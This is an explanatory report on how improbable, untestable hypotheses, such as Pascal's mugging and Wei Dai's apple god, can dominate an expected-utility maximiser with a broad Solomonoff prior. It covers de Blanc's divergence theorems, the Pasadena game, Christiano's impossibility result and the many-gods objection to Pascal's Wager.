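# Can implausible hypotheses in a broad prior control an expected-utility maximiser's choices?

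## What does it mean for an implausible hypothesis to control a choice?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. An agent that follows it lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, and picks the act with the best average result. The theory doesn't specify which possibilities to list. Many people who work on induction want to include every hypothesis the agent could describe. Some of these are odd, such as hidden gods, simulators who run our world on a computer, and strangers who promise astronomical rewards for small favours (the case known as Pascal's mugging). Even if each odd hypothesis has a minute probability, it can still affect what the agent does, because the agent multiplies probabilities by stakes.

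In an online discussion, Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, raised the case of a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. An agent that gives this god enough probability will never eat apples, even if everything it observes is ordinary. The apple god is a strange hypothesis, meaning one that attaches large stakes to the agent's choice and either has a very low prior probability or cannot be tested by any expected observation.

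### Utilities, priors and updating

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over hypotheses, of each hypothesis's probability times the utility the act would have if that hypothesis were true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes it.

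If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The sizes of the gaps between outcomes therefore matter as well as their order, and a strange hypothesis can make up for its low probability with a large gap. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act wins, so a stake is large only relative to the other stakes in the choice.

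The probabilities come from a prior, which is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before taking any evidence into account. Someone who picks up a coin and thinks there is a one in five chance that it has two heads has a prior of 0.2 for that hypothesis and 0.8 for an ordinary coin. To update by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the coin lands heads, the two-headed hypothesis gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the ordinary one gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which rescale to one third and two thirds.

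The same step is easier to follow in odds. The odds that the coin is two-headed began at 1 to 4 and rose to 1 to 2 after the first head. Each further head doubles them, so after five heads in total they are 8 to 1. An updating agent is one that conditions its prior on its observations in this way and then maximises expected utility.

### Description length and the Solomonoff prior

An agent that wants to consider every hypothesis has to spread its probability over infinitely many of them. The best-known method for doing so comes from a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff. It relies on description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that states a hypothesis. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because no program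 much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

The Solomonoff prior is a prior over computable hypotheses in which each extra bit of description length roughly halves a hypothesis's weight. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Marcus Hutter's short guide to the field, defines the prior probability of a string of data as the chance that a universal computer prints it when given a random program. If a fair coin chooses the program bit by bit, each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so a particular 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million.

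These lengths, and therefore the weights, depend on the programming language, or universal machine, but hardly at all on how large a world the hypothesis describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, stresses in his essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* that Solomonoff's measure counts a model's code and ignores the memory or time needed to run it. A billion extra galaxies that obey the same equations add almost nothing to the program's length. Once a program describes an afterlife, a billion extra years of bliss there presumably add almost nothing either.

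### Why anyone wants a broad prior

A broad prior gives positive probability to a very wide class of hypotheses, for instance every computable one. The main argument for it is that Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the person with the coin had given the two-headed hypothesis a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero even after a thousand heads in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says that surprising evidence raises confidence in a theory that predicted it, unless that confidence is "zero to begin with".

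Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace this idea to Epicurus, who held around 300 BC that one should never disregard a theory consistent with the observations. Ockham's razor instead favours keeping only the simplest theory. Solomonoff's prior is a compromise that keeps every consistent theory but gives simpler ones more weight. Recent mathematical work, such as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), still presents the prior alongside both maxims.

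Philosophers call a stricter version of the demand Regularity. It requires that any logically consistent proposition get a probability above zero. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended it in 1955 by arguing that an agent that violates it will accept some set of bets on which it cannot gain and might lose. How bad that is is open to dispute. In a well-known counterexample to Regularity, an agent spreads its confidence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1. It gives zero probability to the coin's being exactly fair, yet it does not seem incoherent. But the counterexample needs a continuum of hypotheses. Programs form a countable list, so each can have a positive weight, such as one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on.

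Some theorems also support using a broad prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the main ones for a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of every hypothesis in a class. If the data come from any hypothesis in the class, the mixture's predictions converge with probability 1 to that hypothesis's own. The theorems also limit the mixture's extra log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. Compared with a hypothesis whose prior weight is 2 to the power −k, the mixture's total extra loss is at most k bits, however long the sequence runs. So even if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of only 2 to the power −100, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more in total than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

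A set of hypotheses controls a choice when it changes which act has the higher expected utility. Control is different from both common senses of "dominance". The proof uses the first sense, in which the prior, as a mixture, dominates every hypothesis in the class. This means that the probability the prior gives to any sequence of data is at least the hypothesis's weight times the probability the hypothesis gives. In decision theory, one act dominates another when it turns out better in every possible state of the world.

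Sterkenburg doubts that any prior deserves to be called universal. Restricting attention to computable hypotheses is an assumption about the world, and the mixture over all of them is not itself computable, for a reason that goes back to Hilary Putnam (1963). Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Real agents can therefore at best approximate the ideal mixture, but an approximation can still easily include implausible hypotheses such as the apple god.

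More importantly for this problem, the theorems are about predicting observations. Everything anyone observes before death is the same whether or not the apple god exists, so an agent can predict its whole life perfectly and still have no idea whether to eat the apple.

### Improbable is not the same as untestable

An improbable hypothesis is easy to confuse with an untestable one. It is very improbable that a particular lottery ticket will win on Saturday, but the draw will test it. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* gives an example of a hypothesis that is probable but untestable. A photon leaves Earth for the empty space between superclusters, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries it beyond any possible observation. Nobody can then check that the photon still exists, but it would be silly to think that it vanished when checking became impossible, because its survival follows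 from equations that have passed many tests.

Yudkowsky calls this belief in the "implied invisible". He contrasts it with belief in the "additional invisible", an unobservable event or law that the tested theory does not entail. His later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* gives an untestable and absurd example, the claim that the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. He argues that this claim is meaningful and false, even though no experiment will ever test it.

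The apple god is another invisible entity. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change only by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If a strange hypothesis and an ordinary one give the same probability to every observation, that ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. An agent that starts out thinking the godless world is a million times likelier than an otherwise identical world with the god will always think so. Under the Solomonoff prior, these odds depend roughly on the length of the extra clause that describes the god, so a 20-bit clause gives him odds of about one in a million.

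Yudkowsky's advice is to leave additional invisibles at their unaltered prior probability and not track them. This is hard to fault as a policy for belief. He notes that it fails in theory when the stakes are extreme. His example is undetectable demons who will torture an unimaginably large number of people, somewhere nobody can check, if you ever say the word "Niblick". He could not think of a case where the policy fails in human practice, and he may well be right about people. But an agent that strictly maximises expected utility multiplies the unaltered prior by the stakes whether or not it has tracked the hypothesis.

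### The reversal inequality

How much probability does a strange hypothesis need? Suppose an agent is choosing between act A, eating apples, and act B, going without, and that its choice does not itself alter the probabilities of the hypotheses. Sort the hypotheses into strange ones, with total probability p, and ordinary ones, with total probability 1 − p. Taking the probability-weighted average over the ordinary ones, A is better than B by d. Over the strange ones, B is better than A by s. Then

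EU(A) − EU(B) = (1 − p)d − ps

and B has the higher expected utility exactly when ps is greater than (1 − p)d. If all the agent's utilities lie within a range of width R, no hypothesis can favour B by more than R, so s cannot exceed R either. The strange set can therefore reverse the choice only if

pR > (1 − p)d.

This reversal inequality follows arithmetically from the definition of expected utility and is not a published theorem. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because s reaches R only if every strange hypothesis puts B at the top of the scale and A at the bottom. If we add a second god who rewards people for eating apples, with the same weight and the same reward, s falls to zero.

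If R is 1 and apples are worth a hundredth of that, then d = 0.01, and the strange hypotheses need a total probability above 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. That is a high probability for hypotheses about unseen gods. If R is a billion times larger and d stays the same, the threshold drops to about one in a hundred billion. The last column of the table gives the longest description a single hypothesis could have and still clear the threshold alone, if a hypothesis of n bits has a weight of exactly 2^−n.

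| Range of utilities, R (with d = 0.01) | Total probability the strange set must exceed | Longest single hypothesis that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.0099 | 6 bits |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 16 bits |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100 million | 26 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 100 billion | 36 bits |

Six bits are too few to describe much in an ordinary programming language. Thirty-six are still not many, but the trend is worrying because each doubling of the range allows about one more bit.

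Dividing through gives the same condition in terms of odds, p/(1 − p) > d/R. Only the ratio of d to R matters, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. A strange hypothesis therefore does not need a vast R if d is small enough. For example, if an agent is almost indifferent between an apple and a pear, with d at a millionth of its range, gods with a total probability of about one in a million can reverse its choice.

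### How the apple god gains control

The most familiar way for an implausible hypothesis to control a choice is through large stakes. Suppose the god's reward is worth a billion on a scale where a lifetime of apples is worth 0.01, and that he takes 30 bits to describe, so his probability is a little under one in a billion. By giving up apples, the agent gains about 0.93 in expectation and loses 0.01, so it gives them up. If the reward were worth only 1, it would add less than a billionth to the expected value of abstaining.

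Large prior weight can control the choice without an extravagant reward. In Dai's own version, the agent simply has a high prior for the god. Suppose that prior is 0.02 and R = 1. The god contributes 0.02 to the case for abstaining and the ordinary hypotheses contribute 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 to the case for apples, so the agent abstains. Because p is a total, the weight can be spread over many gods. No prior can give more than a hundred hypotheses a probability of one per cent each, so nearly every hypothesis in an infinite list has a tiny probability. But a thousand gods at 0.00002 each, all against apples, have the same effect as one god at 0.02.

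Such control lasts because the hypothesis is immune to evidence. Dai's god gives no signs, so the probability stays the same however many people the agent sees eat apples. If the god instead gave a visible sign of displeasure half of the time somebody ate an apple, an agent that started at 0.02 and saw ten other people eat apples with no sign would have to divide the odds by 1,024. The probability would fall to about 0.00002, far below the threshold, and the agent could go back to eating apples.

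Immunity can also give a hypothesis control that it did not have at the start. Suppose an agent assigns a prior of 0.001 to the correct physical theory, 0.00002 to the same theory with the apple god attached, and the rest to rival theories without gods. Suppose also that apples are worth 0.01 on every godless theory and that R is 1. At first the god is far too improbable to affect the choice, and the agent eats apples. The agent then runs physics experiments unrelated to gods, which eliminate the rivals but leave the odds between the two remaining theories at 50 to 1. The god's probability rises to 1/51, or about 0.0196, which is nearly twice what is needed to change the choice, so the agent gives up apples.

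## Can the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks?

If an agent's utilities have no upper limit, neither does the range R in the reversal inequality, so no fixed threshold protects the agent. It is safe only if the probabilities of hypotheses shrink fast enough to offset their growing stakes. The stranger's promise in Pascal's mugging seems to violate this condition. Peter de Blanc later proved that under a broad prior the condition fails infinitely often, even if nobody makes a promise.

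### The two muggings

Yudkowsky named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and claims that our world is a computer simulation. If he isn't paid, he says, he will use magic powers from outside it to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too large to write out in digits. Yudkowsky grants that the story is very improbable, since it requires an outside computer of enormous capacity and a stranger who is in touch with its operator. But he argues that its probability is still far greater than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

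Bostrom's (2009) version, in *Pascal's mugging*, is a dialogue that uses numbers small enough to write out. His Pascal maximises expected utility and values every happy day equally, with no upper limit. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him, or 1 util. An unarmed mugger claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension and offers Pascal happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has such powers and will keep any promise he makes.

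A promise of 10 quadrillion days is then worth 1 util in expectation, the same as the wallet is worth to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which is worth 100 utils in expectation. Handing over the wallet has an expected gain of 99 utils, so Pascal does it. All the values in this calculation are finite.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it is giving the mugger a single probability that covers every promise, however extravagant, before the mugger names the size of his own. Earlier, when the mugger was offering money, Pascal trusted him less as the offers grew. He saw perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back and a much lower chance of getting 20,000. If his credence in a promise of N days always stayed below 1 in N, no promise would ever be worth the wallet. A more careful Pascal would therefore refuse to give a single probability for all promises. Whether an agent can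 refuse depends on its prior.

### How a short description can name a vast number

Under the Solomonoff prior, the weight of the hypothesis "he will deliver N days" depends on how many bits it takes to specify N and the rest of the story. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. A typical number near 2^1000 takes about 1,000 bits to specify, which cuts the weight of the promise by a factor of about 2^1000 and roughly offsets the number of days promised. If every number were like this, and the rest of the story took C bits, each promise would be worth about 2^−C utils at most, too little to justify Pascal handing over his wallet.

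Some numbers, though, have descriptions far shorter than their digits. Yudkowsky writes his in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, which makes 3↑↑↑3 a tower of threes more than 7.6 trillion levels high. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation. A few lines of code can compute any of these numbers, given enough time and memory, and adding an arrow barely lengthens the code.

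A tower of four threes is already large enough to outweigh the prior's penalty. It equals 3 to the power 7,625,597,484,987, which has about 3.6 trillion digits. Suppose the mugger's whole story takes 10,000 bits, so that its weight is 2^−10,000, or about 1 in 10^3010. Multiplying the tower by this weight removes only about 3,010 of those digits. The prior doesn't count running time against a program, so no further penalty offsets the remaining stakes.

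The agent also has to consider that the stranger might kill the people because it paid. Its choice therefore depends on the difference between the probability that they die if it refuses and the probability that they die if it pays. Yudkowsky worried that the two would not match exactly. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a mismatch of 1 in 10^3010 outweighs the five dollars and everything else on Earth. He said that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory answer.

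### De Blanc's assumptions

De Blanc was among those who discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006. The simpler of his two theorems comes from *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). We can picture the environment as a box that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. Its utility depends on what the box returns.

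He assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every computable rule for the box that fits the results so far. He also assumes that these probabilities have a computable lower bound, meaning that some procedure can take any program for a rule and return a positive number no greater than the rule's probability. The Solomonoff prior has such a bound. No procedure can compute every rule's exact description length, but the length of any program for a rule gives a lower bound on the rule's weight.

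The remaining assumption is that utility is unbounded and computable. (It is enough for its absolute value to stay at or above some unbounded computable function.) Under these assumptions, the series for the expected utility of every untried input does not converge. Bounded utilities always give convergent series, so with this kind of prior, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

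*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving forever. A policy fixes what the agent will do after any history, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. No computation can read an infinite sequence, so de Blanc requires something weaker than computability. A procedure must be able to examine a finite opening stretch of the sequence and certify a lower bound on its total utility, and there must be no limit to how high these bounds can go. An agent that gains one util for every happy day it perceives, and never loses any, meets this condition.

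The expected utility of every policy is then either +∞ or undefined, and it is always undefined if the utility function is also unbounded below in the same way. De Blanc thought his most philosophically questionable assumption was perhaps that utility depends on perceptions, because this is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about the friends themselves.

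### The proof

De Blanc's 2007 proof starts from a numbered list of all programs. Each program receives the input that the agent is considering, and either runs forever or returns a number. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program up to number n returns. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to compute.

He shows that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Suppose that it overtook some computable function f only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that lies above B everywhere. But Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, implies that some program in the list returns F(p), where p is the program's own number. B(p) covers this program, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the claim that F lies above B everywhere.

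Any program that returns a number v can be turned into an environment by wrapping it in a template. For inputs the agent has already tried, the wrapped program returns what the box actually returned. For any other input, it runs the original program to get v, then searches the possible results until it finds one whose utility is at least v in absolute value, and returns that. The search always ends because utility is unbounded, so the wrapped program is a computable rule that fits all the data so far. Because the wrapping is mechanical, we can compute a lower bound on the wrapped program's probability from the original program's index.

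Let q(n) be a whole number large enough that every wrapped program up to number n has a probability of at least 1/q(n) if it halts. This q is computable, so B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, some program up to number n returns B(n), and its wrapped version has a probability of at least 1/q(n) and a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. The product of its probability and utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value.

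Suppose the lower bound on the prior probability of the nth wrapped program is as small as 2^(−1000n), which is about 1 in 10^3010 for the tenth program. Because 2^(1000n) is a computable function, B exceeds it infinitely often, so the expected-utility series has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more. A series can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this one cannot converge, whatever order the agent adds the terms in.

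*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a more concrete construction that doesn't use B. For each m, one program replays everything the agent has observed and then repeats a chosen experience m↑↑↑m times. The program's length is a huge constant C plus about log m bits to specify m, so its weight is about 2^−C/m. If utility is proportional to the number of repetitions, the expected-utility sum diverges. (Weights proportional to 1/m would add up to infinity, so m needs slightly more bits than this, but the expected-utility sum still diverges with weights proportional to 1/m².) This version is easier to picture, but it relies on that assumption about utility, whereas De Blanc's search works for any unbounded computable utility function, however slowly it rises.

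### No mugger, and no help from evidence

For every act the agent could take, the expected-utility sum already has infinitely many large terms, so the proof doesn't need anyone to make a threat or a promise. A mugger only draws attention to one of these terms. The expected utility fails to converge whether the agent pays him or refuses.

More evidence doesn't help either. Each troublesome environment gave a probability of 1 to everything the agent has seen, so by Bayes' rule its probability can't fall. It rises as the evidence eliminates rivals, just as the apple god's did after the physics experiments. A longer history needs a longer template, which lowers the bound on the prior weights, but the new bound is still computable and B outgrows it too. The 2009 theorem holds after any finite history, as long as utility is unbounded over the futures that remain possible.

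The environments in both proofs behave the same way whatever the agent does next. The wrapped box returns the same result for every untried input, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one of those inputs to another. We might then hope to rescue the choice by subtracting the utility of one act from that of the other under each hypothesis before summing, because all these environments would contribute zero.

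A small change to the template, which is not in de Blanc's papers, defeats this. Let the utility function be unbounded above, and let the box return the jackpot for input A and some fixed, ordinary result for input B. The same argument then gives infinitely many hypotheses that each add at least 1 to A's expected advantage over B, and swapping the inputs gives infinitely many that each subtract at least 1 from it. The series of differences therefore has no sum either.

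### What "undefined" means for a choice

An expected utility of +∞ is a poor guide to choice. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if the game lasts n tosses. The probability of that is 2^−n, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected payoff, and the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a one-half chance of playing the game also has an expected payoff of +∞, as does a version with every payoff doubled. An agent that assigns +∞ to every policy has to treat them all as equally good.

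Diminishing returns don't solve the problem. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that the value of money grows only with its logarithm, which makes the St Petersburg game worth a finite amount. But as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes, one can easily design another lottery with infinite expected utility. Payoffs of e to the power 2^n would be enough. The logarithm is computable and has no upper limit, so de Blanc's theorems apply to it as well.

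If an option's expected value is undefined, then by expected value alone it is no better than any other option, no worse and not equally good, and it cannot be compared even with itself (Wilkinson, *The unexpected value of the future*). Tarsney (2018) concludes in *Exceeding Expectations* that if one of two options has an undefined expectation, a theory based only on expectations permits either. Such a theory would therefore permit an agent in de Blanc's position to pay the mugger, refuse him or do something plainly harmful.

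This failure differs from the one in the mugging, where a strange hypothesis controls the choice. Under de Blanc's assumptions, no act has a higher expected utility than another, so there is no ranking for such a hypothesis to reverse.

In practice an agent would have to stop adding, perhaps after the first billion programs, and would get a definite answer. But programs further down the list can shift the difference in expected utility between two acts by any amount in either direction, so the answer may depend more on where the agent stopped than on its beliefs about the world. I think this is more worrying for a real decision-maker, because the agent would have a definite answer and no sign that it was arbitrary.

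### The Pasadena game

It is tempting to reply that the strange hypotheses cancel, since for every environment that rewards an act there is another that punishes it. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised a game that shows what is wrong with this. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n, and a negative payoff is a loss. The payoffs run 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

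1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the series converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If we instead take two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, the same terms add up to about 1.04.

We can reach any total by choosing the order in which we add the terms. The gains and the losses each add up to infinity. To reach 1.5, we add gains until the total passes 1.5 (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 is about 1.53), then losses until it drops below 1.5 (subtracting 1/2 leaves about 1.03), then gains again, and so on. The terms shrink towards zero, so the swings around 1.5 narrow and the total settles there. The same method can give a million or minus a million for the same game.

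The order of the terms does not affect the sum of a series that converges absolutely, meaning that the sum stays finite even when every negative term is made positive. Bounded utilities guarantee absolute convergence, because if no utility exceeds M in absolute value, the probability-weighted sum of the absolute values cannot exceed M either. The claim that two sets of hypotheses cancel then has a fixed meaning, because each set has a finite total that we can compare with the other's.

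Without absolute convergence, how good an act looks depends on how we pair the hypotheses. Suppose an act leads to utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. The weighted terms are then 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, …. If we pair each gain with the loss after it, every pair is negative and the act looks bad. But we could also set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain after it, which makes every pair positive and the act look good. Anyone who says that gods who reward an act cancel gods who punish it has chosen one of many possible pairings.

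The coin tosses in the Pasadena game happen in sequence, which might give its series a privileged order. Nover and Hájek rejected this reply, but *Putting Expectations in Order* (online 2022) argues that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order and that the theory's real problem with the game is too many conflicting verdicts. It is hard to see how a privileged order would help with a broad prior, because hypotheses do not occur one after another and their order in a list of programs depends on the programming language. Unlike the terms of the Pasadena series, those of De Blanc's series do not shrink to zero, so no order gives it a finite sum.

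Wilkinson notes that any option with a positive chance of leading to a Pasadena game, however small, also has an undefined expected value. He doubts that this alone should worry us, since we may know that nobody will ever play the game. He also points out that giving positive probability to every possible outcome is a weaker commitment than giving it to every possible probability distribution over outcomes. Both replies are reasonable for a human, but they are not available to an agent with a broad prior over computable hypotheses, because de Blanc's proof requires only deterministic environments, and the agent has already given each of those a positive probability.

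### The ways out, and a common misreading

De Blanc's 2009 paper ends with four ways to avoid its result, three of which change the agent's utility function or its hypotheses. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions. The theorem would then no longer apply, and whether expected utility converges would depend on the details of the utility function. The agent could also use a smaller set of hypotheses that leaves out some computable environments. Or it could have a bounded utility function, which de Blanc thought might be the simplest approach. This guarantees convergence but has drawbacks, which this report discusses with the other changes to the decision rule.

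His remaining suggestion is an uncomputable utility function. In his example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its description length, which is unbounded, and he states that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is right for his illustrative prior, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2^−i. Writing down i takes only about log i bits, so utility rises very slowly while the weight halves at every step.

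Under the Solomonoff prior, an uncomputable utility function can have a divergent expectation, even though the proof does not cover such functions. The prior gives the sequence that repeats the number n forever a weight of at least some constant times 1/(n(log n)²). If the utility of this sequence is about log n for most n, the corresponding terms of the expected utility are at least about 1/(n log n), up to a constant, and their sum diverges.

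De Blanc proved that unbounded utilities clash with a certain kind of prior. He did not prove that they are incoherent, as readers sometimes think. For example, a coherent agent could give a probability of 2^−n to receiving n utils, for every positive whole number n. Its utilities have no upper limit, but its expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which equals 2.

The agent escapes de Blanc's result because it sets its probabilities according to the stakes. It gives 3↑↑↑↑3 utils a probability of 2 to the power −3↑↑↑↑3, whereas the Solomonoff prior would give a vastly higher one because the number is so easy to describe. The agent's prior has no computable lower bound of the kind de Blanc's proof requires. To find out how small a program's weight might be, we would have to run the program and see what it returns, and we can't tell in advance whether it will finish. The computable lower bound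 is therefore the assumption to reject if we want to keep both unbounded utilities and a very wide class of hypotheses, and penalising high-stakes hypotheses is a way of rejecting it.

### Later results and replies

Paul Christiano's post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) comes closer to the charge of incoherence, because it assumes nothing about the prior. Christiano considers an agent with preferences over all possible lotteries, including those with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose there is a baseline outcome X0 and a series of better ones, X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would then give up a sure X1 for a one-half chance of X2 (with X0 otherwise), a sure X2 for a one-half chance of X4, and so on. Now take the lottery

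1/2 X0 + 1/4 X1 + 1/8 X2 + 1/16 X4 + …

and improve every part of it. Replace X0 with an even chance of X0 or X1, replace X1 with an even chance of X0 or X2, and carry on down the list. The new chance of X0 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. The new chance of X1 is 1/4, that of X2 is 1/8, and so on. We have made every part strictly better and ended up with the lottery we started with. An agent that prefers a lottery whenever each of its parts is better must therefore prefer this one to itself.

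Several commenters objected to the argument's use of an infinite mixture. They argued that an agent can have unbounded utilities without paradox if it considers extreme outcomes unlikely enough that its beliefs never take the form of such a lottery. Christiano agreed that he had assumed preferences over completely arbitrary lotteries, but replied that our actual uncertainty, for example about the number of happy people there will ever be, seems to diverge in much the same way.

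The commenters' way of avoiding the problem fails for an agent with the Solomonoff prior, as one of them explained. A short program can pick a target utility at random, using the probabilities of the St Petersburg game, and then search for an outcome that reaches it. The prior gives this program positive probability, so every act the agent considers already carries some chance of a St Petersburg game.

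*Evaluating the Infinite* keeps the unbounded utilities but calculates with the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite quantities such as ω and allows normal arithmetic with them. The method adds up the contribution of each level of utility in turn. A chance p of playing the St Petersburg game is then worth p × log₂(ω), so halving p halves the value and the ties disappear. Christiano's argument still applies because it uses no numbers, so any ranking that covers his lotteries has to give up one of his conditions.

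Hyperreal values also do not reduce the influence of strange hypotheses. If heaven is worth kω and has a probability of p, the wager on it is worth pkω, which is more than any finite good however small p is. The agent can rank its options again, but tiny chances of the largest rewards determine the ranking. This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires a small enough chance of a great prize to be worth less than a guaranteed smaller one.

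Recent work on idealised agents also uses bounded utilities, though for a different reason. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that plans with a Solomonoff-style prior over environments, maximises a stream of rewards. De Blanc named it as the kind of agent he had in mind. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions, provided they are continuous. Roughly, this means that for any margin we choose, a long enough opening stretch of a history must determine the utility of the whole history to within that margin.

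They require the utility function to be continuous so that a best policy exists. In their example of a discontinuous one, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at time t, so it always does better to wait one more step and has no best policy. If there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function must also be bounded. This rules out a utility function that counts the happy days before the first unhappy one, because the count can still grow without limit after any number of happy days. De Blanc's theorems therefore do not apply to agents with continuous utility functions, and their expected utilities always converge.

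## When do opposed strange hypotheses cancel out?

If an agent's utilities are bounded, the strange hypotheses on each side of a choice have a definite total effect on expected utility, so we can ask whether the two totals cancel out. Many people who hear about the apple god assume that they must. They reason that for every god who punishes apple eaters there could be another who rewards them, and conclude that we can ignore both. Blaise Pascal's critics have used a similar argument since the eighteenth century.

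### Pascal's Wager and the many gods

Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that we should wager that God exists because it is the best bet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets the argument out, someone who wagers for God gets infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite utility. Let p be the probability that God exists and f the utility of wagering for him if he doesn't. The expected utility of the wager is then

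∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

for every positive p. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility, so even someone who thinks God very unlikely ought to wager for him.

Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Pascal considers only two possibilities, that God exists and that he doesn't, and every other god falls under the second. J. L. Mackie pointed out that salvation might belong to the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to add more gods. For each real number x, there might be a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity.

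Not every rival god weakens Pascal's wager. Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that a god who offers only finite rewards loses to one who offers infinite rewards. To weaken the wager, rivals must also disagree about what earns salvation. If any sincere belief in a god is enough, gods who differ only in their favourite number pose no problem. Michael Martin's "perverse master" is more troublesome because he punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

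Pascal's defenders have mostly replied that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expectations, we should bet on the most probable one. Jeff Jordan suggested dismissing outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and Schlesinger appealed to simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the data equally well. They argued that all of God's traditional attributes follow from the single idea of an absolutely perfect being, whereas rival conceptions leave open questions whose answers make them more complicated.

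James Franklin defends Pascal's wager on historical grounds, arguing that Pascal was writing for worldly men in the Paris of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answered that such men knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and ancient paganism, and could easily have thought of more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* also criticises defenders who admit only "genuine" religious options for never defining "genuine".

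An agent with a broad prior can't use Franklin's defence, since it has already given some probability to every god it can describe. It can appeal to tradition and simplicity, but if a tradition or a shorter description makes one god more probable than his opposite, the two don't cancel out.

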